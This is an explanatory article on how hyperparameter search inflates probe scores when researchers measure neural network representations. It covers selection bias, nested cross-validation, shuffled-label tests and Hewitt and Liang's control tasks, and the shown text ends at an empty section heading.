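# Hyperparameter search in probing, and how it can make a representation look more informative than it is

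## Probes and the settings a researcher chooses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the input. The network might be a language model, and the property a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a sentence or the presence of a dangerous request. Before training a probe, the researcher has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not determine, such as the layer to read from or the strength of the penalty on large weights. As is common throughout machine learning, researchers usually try several values and keep the ones that score best. This causes a particular problem in probing because researchers use the probe's score to measure the network, and a search can raise the score without any change in the network.

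### What a probe measures

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. The representation of the input is this vector, usually taken from one layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, a widely used review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as a function f from an input x to an output, and the representation at layer l as f_l(x). The probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. To train it, the researcher collects inputs with known values of z, runs them through the network, and adjusts the weights of g until its predictions fit those values, while keeping the network's weights frozen.

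The simplest probes are linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the general form, which for classification amounts to softmax(Wh + b). Here h is the representation, W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the raw results into probabilities that add up to one. If h is the representation of "meets" in "the committee meets on Tuesday", a part-of-speech probe might output 0.93 for verb, 0.05 for noun and small remainders for other parts of speech.

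Researchers have drawn different conclusions from a high score. Belinkov found that some treat it as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information is, often without defining these terms. He also found that some treat a low score as a sign that the property is absent or unusable. Barez and colleagues more cautiously say that high accuracy shows the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it, since a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it. The second possibility gives a researcher with a disappointing result a legitimate reason to change the probe and try again.

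### The choices made before training

A setting is one full choice of everything fixed before training. Part of it, including the layer and the pooling rule, determines which vector the probe receives. The layer matters because information about a property can grow and fade across layers. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) found that signs of an AI agent misusing a tool peaked in the intermediate layers of language models and declined towards the last. Pooling is needed because each layer produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), while the probe needs one for the whole text (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Common pooling rules take the last token's vector, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum in each dimension.

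Pooling can change a result greatly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the requests hidden in very long prompts. One that took the maximum of a moving average missed under 2%, but it raised false alarms on almost 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

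The researcher also chooses the probe's architecture. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, while a multi-layer probe passes them through one or more hidden layers and can compute more complicated functions. The width of a multi-layer probe is the number of units in each hidden layer. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used one or two hidden layers and five widths from 50 to 1,000 units, giving ten architectures for a single task.

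Other settings control how the probe is fitted. Regularisation penalises large weights, so that the probe fits its training examples less closely. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the researchers minimise the average prediction loss plus α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the squared size of the weights and α is the strength of the penalty, which they tune. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the stopping rule decides when the adjustments end. Voita and Titov halved the learning rate whenever a pass through the training data (an epoch) did not reach a new minimum loss on separate development data, and stopped after four such epochs in a row. In *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), training ran for up to 50 epochs, stopping when the loss levelled off, and the reported result came from the epoch with the highest validation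 accuracy, which makes the choice of epoch a small search in itself.

Researchers have to choose which layer to probe even when the probe itself has nothing to tune. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a "mass-mean" probe, which has a closed-form solution and no training hyperparameters, but still compares 32 layers to decide where to apply it.

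The researcher also decides how to scale and weight the training data, and how much of it to use. Feature scaling, usually standardisation to zero mean and unit variance, stops dimensions with large values from dominating the fit. Class weights make errors on rare labels count for more; Jiao and Anderson set them so that each class in each of their benchmarks carried the same total weight. The amount of training data limits what the probe can learn. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, probed networks that process electrocardiograms, including an untrained network with random weights. With 1% of the labelled data, probes on the untrained network scored 0.499 on heart-rhythm labels, no better than guessing. With all of the data, probes on the same representations scored 0.787.

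The last setting is the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the probe's initial weights and, often, the order of its training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with using the seed with the median validation loss, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average and by 0.003 for the median architecture. The choice of architecture had a larger effect. At the median seed, the test loss was 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe and 0.025 for the best architecture.

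### How a menu grows, and how a search goes

The menu is the list of settings from which a researcher chooses the final one, and K is its size. Each added choice multiplies K by its number of options. A model with 32 layers, 4 pooling rules and 3 penalty strengths gives 32 × 4 × 3 = 384 settings. Adding a choice between raw and standardised features doubles this to 768, five learning rates bring it to 3,840, and ten seeds to 38,400. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched over layers, four pooling rules and three penalties on five language models, and kept the best combination for each model.

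*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software framework for probing, counts the probes in a whole study as n × m × z × k, where n is the number of representations, m the number of tasks, z the number of probe types and k the number of hyperparameter configurations for each type. Such a grid becomes a set of results to choose from when someone reports one probe because of its score. Not every large grid is used this way. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes 864 probes, the product of three probe types, three language models, three numerical precisions and 32 combinations of dataset, layer and token position. The study measures how all the usable probes respond to small numerical changes, so it doesn't need to pick the best one.

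Many researchers search without a written grid. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence. A linear probe on layer 16 with mean pooling reaches 81% accuracy. Using the last token's vector instead gives 84%, so the researcher keeps that and tries layer 20, which gives 83%, then layer 14, which gives 86%. A weaker penalty gives 85%, and adding a hidden layer of 200 units gives 88%. That seems good enough, so the researcher moves on to whether the subject is singular or plural, and the same process leads to a different layer and a different probe. The finished table has one number per task. The first number is the best of six runs, but the size of the search, K, is hard to state even for the researcher, because a worse sixth result would have led to a seventh run.

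Automated searches do the same thing more systematically. Some proceed in stages. *H-Probes* (2026) trained probes of four sizes, found the best layer for each, and then varied the learning rate and the number of training steps. This takes far fewer runs than a full grid, although the search could have ended on any setting in the grid.

### Data splits and scores

The meaning of a search's best score depends on the data used to compare settings. Researchers usually split their data into three parts: a training set to fit the probe's weights, a validation (or development) set to compare settings, and a test set held back for the final evaluation. If a researcher adjusts settings while watching the test score, knowledge of the test set can "leak" into the probe, and the score no longer measures how well the probe handles new data. The *Cross-validation* page in the manual for scikit-learn,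 a popular machine-learning library, warns of this problem. *H-Probes* used test data in this way, picking layers by the lowest test error.

When labelled data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five folds, train on four, evaluate on the fifth, repeat until they have evaluated on every fold, and average the results. Jiao and Anderson chose their layer and penalty using validation folds inside the training data, refitted the selected probe on all the training data, and evaluated it once on the test set.

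The most familiar score is accuracy, the fraction of predictions that are correct. For a two-label task, accuracy depends on a threshold, normally a probability of 0.5, and it makes a probe look better than it is when one label is common. If 95% of prompts are harmless, a probe that labels every prompt harmless is 95% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

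AUROC can also be misleading when a label is rare. With 10 positive and 10,000 negative examples, a probe that ranks every positive above 95% of the negatives has an AUROC of at least 0.95. Yet a threshold low enough to catch every positive can also produce 500 false positives. Estimates based on a handful of positives are also unstable. For one label with three positive test cases, Berger and colleagues found a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.91 for one of their networks. When scores are this noisy, picking the highest is not a reliable way to find the best setting.

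Cross-entropy, also called log-loss, is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Since −log p is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows quickly as p approaches 0, confident mistakes raise the loss most.

### Why a prediction costs bits

Cross-entropy can also be interpreted as the length of a message. A sender knows whether each of many prompts is safe or unsafe, and a receiver has the representations and the trained probe but not the labels. Without the probe, the sender uses one bit per label, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. If the probe gives "safe" a probability of 3/4 for each of two prompts, the pair safe–safe has probability 9/16, each mixed pair 3/16, and unsafe–unsafe 1/16. The sender and receiver can agree on the codeword 0 for safe–safe, 10 and 110 for the mixed pairs, and 111 for unsafe–unsafe. If the probe's probabilities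 are right, the average message is 27/16 bits for two labels, or about 0.84 bits per label.

Codewords cannot all be short, because the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. No codeword may therefore be the beginning of another, and a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^−L of all possible strings. In the example the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The average message is shortest when each outcome's share equals its probability p, so that 2^−L = p and L = −log₂ p. A "safe" label to which the probe gave 3/4 thus takes 0.42 bits, and an "unsafe" label to which it gave 1/4 takes 2 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender encodes many labels together; Voita and Titov put the loss from rounding at no more than one bit for the entire dataset. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this the Shannon–Fano code and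 treats it as the only reasonable one for hypotheses that assign probabilities to data.

Probabilities multiply across labels, so the bits add. The total is −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct label for representation xᵢ. This is the cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset instead of averaged. (Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.) Probes with the same accuracy can have different codelengths. For example, three probes might each get nine of ten two-way labels right. A probe that always gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 needs 4.7 bits for the ten labels, and one that always gives 0.6 needs 8.0. An overconfident probe that always gives 0.999 needs almost 10 bits for its single mistake, which is about what it takes to send all ten labels without a probe.

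This sum applies when the receiver already has the trained probe. A full description length must also account for the probe, which online and variational codes do in different ways, and specifying the chosen setting may take additional bits.

### What a search can distort

Keeping the best of many settings can inflate the score, because some settings score well by chance on the data used to compare them. The effect is sometimes small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best of twelve layers was more accurate than layers chosen on separate data, by an average of between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task.

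A search can also select a probe that has learned the task from its training labels, so that the probe's accuracy is wrongly attributed to the representation. Researchers can check for this with control tasks, which have randomly assigned labels.

Hyperparameter search can favour one representation over another in a comparison. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a method for adapting networks that process brain recordings. Two gains of about 21 points under a fixed probe recipe shrank when they tuned the probes for both the adapted and unadapted networks over the same 30 configurations. The data were insufficient to show whether a smaller benefit remained.

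A researcher can avoid reporting a score inflated by the hyperparameter search by choosing the probe's settings first and then scoring it once on a separate test set. This doesn't show how much of the resulting score comes from the network and how much from the probe. It also doesn't make a comparison fair if the researcher tried thirty settings for one representation and only one for the other.

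## Why the best of many probe runs scores too high

Researchers score a probe on a limited number of examples, so the score depends partly on which examples are in the set. A probe that would label 75% of an endless supply of sentences correctly might score 73% on one set of 500 and 77% on another. For a single probe, these errors average out to zero over many possible sets. But when a researcher scores several settings and keeps the highest score, that score tends to be too high, because a setting is more likely to score highest if its error is upward. Selection bias is the average amount by which this highest score exceeds the true performance of the setting that produced it.

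### How the bias grows with the menu

Write the score of setting k as sₖ = μₖ + εₖ, where μₖ is its true accuracy and εₖ is the sampling error. If the probe labels each example correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the typical size of the error over n examples is the standard error:

σ = √(p(1−p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.0194, so about two thirds of scores fall within 1.94 percentage points of the true accuracy.

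Suppose a researcher tries K settings, and the probe's true accuracy is 75% with each one. The chance that a measured score exceeds 75% by more than x standard errors falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). About K·e^(−x²/2) of the K scores will be that high, and this number drops to one when x = √(2 ln K). If each score has standard error σ, the highest of K independent scores should therefore exceed the true accuracy by roughly σ√(2 ln K).

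This formula shows how the bias grows, but overestimates it for realistic numbers of runs. For ten independent normal errors, the exact expected maximum is 1.54 standard errors, while the formula gives 2.15. The table compares the exact and formula values for the 500-example case, in percentage points, and adds two variations.

| Settings tried (K) | σ√(2 ln K) | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, error correlation 0.9 | Independent errors, 50,000 examples |
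|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Ten runs produce almost half the bias of a thousand, so even an informal search can add substantial bias. Six runs, as in the earlier search for a tense probe, would add about 2.5 points under the same assumptions. Varma and Simon (2006) point out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that if each estimate has an even chance of being too favourable, at least one of K will be too favourable with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For ten independent estimates, that probability is 99.9%.

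The errors in real probe scores are rarely independent, because researchers score every setting on the same examples and some examples are hard for all settings. Each error therefore has a shared part and a separate part. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which setting wins, and it averages to zero. Only the separate part creates bias, and its standard deviation is σ√(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two settings. A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the bias to about a third of its value for independent errors.

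A researcher can estimate this correlation by counting the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If both probes are 75% accurate and their errors are independent, there will be about 188 such examples out of 500. At a correlation of 0.9, there will be only about 19. Probes on neighbouring layers, or with slightly different penalties, will often be this strongly correlated, but a linear probe on an early layer and a multi-layer probe on a late one may not be.

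The bias shrinks in proportion to the standard error as the number of examples grows. A hundred times as many examples makes it ten times smaller, as the last column shows. However, n has to count independent examples. Five hundred sentences from five documents can carry much less information about new documents than 500 sentences from 500 documents, and in that case the formula for σ understates the noise.

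### Real gains and lucky ones

A search also finds settings that really are better. If the true accuracies of 100 settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the same as the standard error, and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 6.9 points above the average. True differences and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so half of that lead, 3.4 points, is selection bias. With 100 equally good settings, the bias would be 4.9 points. If one setting is far better than the others, it will almost always score highest, and the bias nearly disappears.

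In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, lowering its cross-validation error step by step. Because they had designed the data, they could also calculate the true error. On average, both errors fell at first. After about 30 to 40 steps, the cross-validation error kept falling but the true error began to climb slowly, because the search was now fitting the classifier to chance patterns in the 64 examples.

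A larger hyperparameter search can therefore produce a worse classifier as well as an exaggerated score. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale parameter for all its input features with a version that had a separate one for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it had a higher test error on most of the datasets. On one dataset with 13 features, the error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%, even though the flexible version scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

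Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, name these two problems. "Meta-overfitting" is the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error. "Overtuning" is the loss from replacing the current best setting with one that looks better but is actually worse. They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning never improved test performance by more than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting that performed worse than the first or default one.

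Schneider and colleagues consider overtuning the more important problem, because someone who wants a good classifier needs validation scores only to rank the settings. In probing, the score is the result, so the measurement can be misleading even when the search picks the best available setting.

### Tuning on noise and on real data

Varma and Simon measured the bias on data with nothing to learn. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples each, split evenly between two classes. Every sample had 6,000 features of random noise, standing in for gene measurements, so no classifier could truly beat 50% error. On each dataset they tuned a "shrunken centroids" classifier, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average. They chose the value of its one tuning parameter that gave the lowest error in tenfold cross-validation.

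The winning value had an average cross-validation error of 37.8%, but its average error on 20,000 new samples was 50.0%, which is chance. In 18.5% of the datasets, the cross-validation error was below 30%, low enough to be easily mistaken for a discovery. A support vector machine tuned over a grid of two parameters had an average cross-validation error of 41.7% and also did no better than chance on new samples. With 40 samples, the standard error at chance is 7.9 percentage points, so the first classifier's 12.2-point bias is roughly what would be expected from picking the best of ten independent settings.

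The bias was smaller in Cawley and Talbot's tests on the 13 standard datasets, which were larger and contained a real pattern to learn. They tuned a classifier on all the data and then ran cross-validation with the chosen values fixed, as researchers often do. They compared this with repeating the tuning inside every fold, using only that fold's training data. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the estimate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. Although the classifier had only two hyperparameters, the bias on many of the datasets was about as large as the usual differences between competing methods.

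The bias can favor one method over another even when both go through the same procedure. Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut in which researchers tune hyperparameters on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median values for all the other splits. On five of the 13 datasets, this shortcut inflated the scores of one type of classifier significantly more than those of another.

Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 random searches, each with 500 settings, to estimate how data size and validation method affect the gap between validation and test accuracy. For a linear classifier with 500 labelled examples, 100 of them for validation, the best setting's validation accuracy was about 3.0 points higher than its test accuracy. With 5,000 labelled examples, the estimated gap was about 0.5 points. With 500 examples and five repetitions of fivefold cross-validation, it was about 0.2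 points. Using CatBoost, a more flexible classifier, raised the gap by about two points.

These gaps are much smaller than the formula for independent errors suggests. For 500 equally good settings with a true accuracy of 75% and 100 validation examples, the formula gives an expected excess of about 13 points. Real searches contain many similar settings and many poor ones, and both lower the bias. The table above is therefore better read as a guide to how the bias changes with K and n than as a correction to subtract from a published score.

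### What an untouched test set repairs

The remedy is to choose a setting on one set of data and measure its score on another. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first clearly distinguishing, in 1974, between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping" and warn that it can invalidate results.

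In the 500-example calculation, the best of 100 equally good settings scores about 79.9% on the validation set, but its expected score on a fresh test set of 500 examples is 75%. The test set was not used to choose the setting, so its sampling error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Any one test score may still be too high, because its standard error is 1.94 points, but a separate test set removes the upward bias regardless of how many settings were tried.

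Scoring the chosen setting on a separate test set works only if the test score has no influence on the choice. If the researcher scores five equally good finalists from the validation stage on the test set and reports the best, that score is expected to be 2.3 points too high, assuming independent errors. The score is inflated more gradually if the researcher sees a disappointing test result, changes the layer and tries again. *Predicting recovery following stroke* describes this problem for several learning algorithms compared on one "lock box", a set of data set aside and opened only once. The paper recommends two lock boxes where possible, one to pick the best algorithm and another to measure its performance.

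It is less clear how much repeated scoring on the same data inflates results in practice. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues that found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly scored their models on a public test set. They also cite a 2025 study of 64 datasets by Schröder and colleagues, which compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier scores to choose the next setting to try. Bayesian optimisation found slightly better settings but produced larger gaps between validation and test scores, and the part of the gap caused by adapting to earlier scores could persist on large validation sets. These findings suggest that large test sets can be reused many times without much overfitting, but they give a researcher with a few hundred labelled examples little reason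 to expect the same.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

A researcher with 500 labelled examples may not want to give up 100 of them for a single test. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data once, while keeping it out of the choice of the setting that it tests. With the menu of 384 settings from the earlier example, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Divide the 500 examples into five outer folds of 100.
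2. Set the first outer fold aside, and divide the other 400 examples into four inner folds of 100.
3. For each of the 384 settings, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each inner fold is used for scoring once, and average the four scores.
4. Take the setting with the highest average, and train a new probe with it on all 400 examples.
5. Score this probe on the outer fold, and record only that score.
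6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and average the five recorded scores.

This takes 5 × (4 × 384 + 1) = 7,685 training runs, which is usually practical for linear probes. The five outer folds may lead to different settings, so the final average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search, rather than how well any one setting works. If the researcher also needs a single probe, they run the search once more on all 500 examples and report the nested score as the estimate of its performance.

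Every choice that depends on the labels has to happen inside the outer loop. Nesting the choice of penalty does not help if the researcher has already picked the layer using all 500 examples. The folds must also keep related examples together. *Character Information in Language Models*, which probes for properties such as a word's last letter, never puts the same word in both the training and the test data. If the researcher sees the nested score, adds options to the search and runs everything again, the outer folds have influenced the search.

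On Varma and Simon's noise data, the nested procedure gave the shrunken centroids classifier an average error of 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50.0%. For a support vector machine on data in which ten of the 6,000 features truly differed between the classes, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these slight overestimates to the smaller training sets, since each outer round trained on 39 samples and the final classifier trained on 40.

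Smaller training sets can also hide selection bias. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, notes that leaving more data out of training raises the estimated error, while selection lowers it. At some training size the two effects cancel, and the tuned score matches the score on new data. That size depends on the dataset and the search, so a match does not show that the method is unbiased.

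### How large the bias is in recent probing studies

Researchers have checked several language-model probes for this bias and often found little. The gaps in *Character Information in Language Models* mentioned earlier were at most 1.9 points, and came from choosing among 12 layers with 800 examples per task. If the errors were independent and every layer were truly 75% accurate, the expected excess would be about 2.5 points. The gaps did not grow with model depth. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which tests probes that detect false statements by language models, used nested cross-validation with five outer and three inner folds and found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010.

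*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, but its check is less informative. The researchers compressed the representations to a few dimensions, and the inner folds of nested cross-validation chose the number of dimensions from ten options. For one language model, nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.905 and ordinary cross-validation gave 0.910. For another, the nested score was higher, at 0.788 to 0.761. The ordinary scores came from probes fixed at eight dimensions, not from the best of the ten options, so the comparison does not measure how much reporting the best score would inflate the result.

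*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose a layer for each of 12 language models and evaluated that layer on a separate test split. Nine models scored lower on the test split, and the average absolute gap was 4.3%. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more of 12 would fall about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of selection bias. The ranking of the models did not change.

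The largest effect comes from networks that process EEG recordings of brain activity. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, trained probes at every internal stage of six such networks. They chose the best stage by validation score, then calculated what they would have reported if they had chosen by test score. Across 36 cases, choosing by test score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most.

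In nine of the 36 cases, it also reversed the conclusion about whether an inner stage was better than the network's output. If a researcher picks the stage with the highest test score and the output is one of the candidates, the output can never score higher than the chosen stage, whereas it can if the researcher picks the stage using validation data.

Selection bias accounts for only part of these differences. Validation data can also lead researchers to choose a stage that is truly worse for the test data, and Jeon and colleagues' measure includes that loss. On one of their benchmarks, the 1,152 validation examples come from two people and the 1,152 test examples from two others. The best stage for one pair may not be the best for the other, and with so few people, the noise is probably greater than the number of examples suggests.

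### Comparing a search with searches on shuffled labels

A researcher can also find out what a search would have reported if the representation contained nothing relevant. They shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, record the best score, and do this many times. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which looks for a difference between true and false statements in language models' activations, each repetition includes the scan over 29 layers. If A is the real best score and B the number of shuffles, the p-value is:

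p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score of at least A) / (B + 1)

If none of 200 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling the labels only for the winning layer would be too lenient, because it would compare the best of 29 real scores with single scores from shuffled labels.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows how high such a search can score by chance. The study tested whether the activations of four Polish language models distinguish 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels many times and picked the best layer again after each shuffle. The top 5% of these best-layer scores started at an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the case.

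With the real labels, probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 at telling famous names from invented ones, far too high for the choice of layer to explain. The scores were still between 0.93 and 0.99 when Brzezinka chose the layer on held-out data. Predicting whether a model would answer correctly about a famous athlete was much harder, and in one case the probe scored below what a probe could reach with shuffled labels.

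When the real effect is very strong, the simpler Bonferroni correction can be enough. It divides the usual significance threshold by the number of settings tried. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which probes for signs that a question lacks necessary information, swept 49 layers, so the correction lowered its threshold from 0.05 to about 0.001. Its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The choice of layer therefore cannot explain the whole signal, although 0.686 may still somewhat overestimate its strength.

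In the same paper, probes trained on some kinds of questions worked poorly on others, even though the researchers picked the best layer for each new kind. That choice could only have raised the scores, so selection bias cannot explain the poor results.

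## When tuning lets the probe learn the task itself

A separate test set measures how well a chosen probe handles new examples, but not where the probe's skill came from. A probe can learn part of the task from its training labels, and what it learns carries over to the test data. Suppose a representation only identifies the word at each position. A probe with enough capacity can still learn from its training sentences that "committee" is a noun and "meets" is a verb. The test sentences reuse most of the same words, so the probe also scores well on them, even though the network has computed nothing about grammar. A hyperparameter search for the highest accuracy can favour settings that allow more of this memorising.

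### Random tags as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the parts of speech of English words in newspaper text, using a set of 45 tags. Their control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word, or word type, in the text.
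2. Draw one random tag for each word type, drawing common tags more often so that the overall mix of tags stays similar.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the context. If "meets" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in every sentence.
4. Train a new probe with the same settings on the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word behind a representation and memorizing that word's tag. For words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, which uses the random tags, has a selectivity of 5 points. Its 97% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar, because the probe does almost as well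 on tags unrelated to grammar.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigns each word type to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives accuracy on the real task and selectivity, both in percentage points. The simplest probe for parts of speech was linear. For dependencies, it was bilinear, which is the equivalent for pairs of words.

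| Settings | Probe | Parts of speech: accuracy | Selectivity | Dependencies: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 6.6 |
| Default | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 4.5 | 92.3 | −0.7 |
| Default | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 16.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | One hidden layer | 97.5 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 0.7 |
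| Dropout 0.4 | Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | One hidden layer | 97.2 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| Hand-picked | Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

With default settings, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points but raised accuracy on the random tags from 71.2% to 92.8%. A researcher who looked only at part-of-speech accuracy would choose the one-layer probe with dropout, which reached 97.5% but is among the least selective in the table.

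### Choosing settings by selectivity

Hewitt and Liang varied one setting at a time to see which limited memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes, but it did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. Narrowing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 for parts of speech, or to 50 for dependencies, was more effective and raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity, especially for dependencies, but only in a narrow range of strengths.

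Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than to memorise random ones. The smaller training sets greatly lowered dependency probes' accuracy on the real task. Stopping training early barely changed the selectivity of part-of-speech probes but improved that of dependency probes.

Hewitt and Liang then hand-picked a setting for each probe based on both accuracy and selectivity, which replaced one manual search with another. Varying each control separately gives 21 settings per probe, counting the default. They reported accuracy on the development set, so the hand-picked results contain some selection bias. However, choosing among 21 settings could not plausibly produce a 12-point rise in selectivity by chance.

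A larger problem is that nobody has a rule for trading accuracy against selectivity. For dependencies, the hand-picked probe with one hidden layer lost 1.8 points of accuracy and gained 6.9 points of selectivity. The hand-picked bilinear probe made the opposite trade, with 0.6 points more accuracy than the version with dropout but less than half the selectivity. Another researcher could reasonably have made both choices differently. The record of this search is also unclear, since the hand-picked part-of-speech probes have 45 hidden units in the paper's text and 10 in its table.

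### Untrained networks and small training sets

Probing an untrained network is another way to find out what the probe contributes. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word, with LSTMs that still had their random initial weights. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for the first layer of an untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

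| Labelled sentences used | Untrained network | Trained language model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

Training the network improves tagging by 3 points or 20 points, depending on one setting of the probe. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labels, the probe identifies a word and its neighbours from the untrained network's activations and memorises which tags go with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to name neighbouring words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks' better tagging therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

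The untrained electrocardiogram network of Berger and colleagues also scored far better when the probe had more labels. But a small training set biases results against any property that a probe needs many examples to extract. That may be why dependency accuracy fell in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks with an untrained network, which passed ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.1% accurate on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gave no evidence that the second layer had learned anything useful about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 8.8 points on the second layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer relied less on word identity.

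### What a control score depends on

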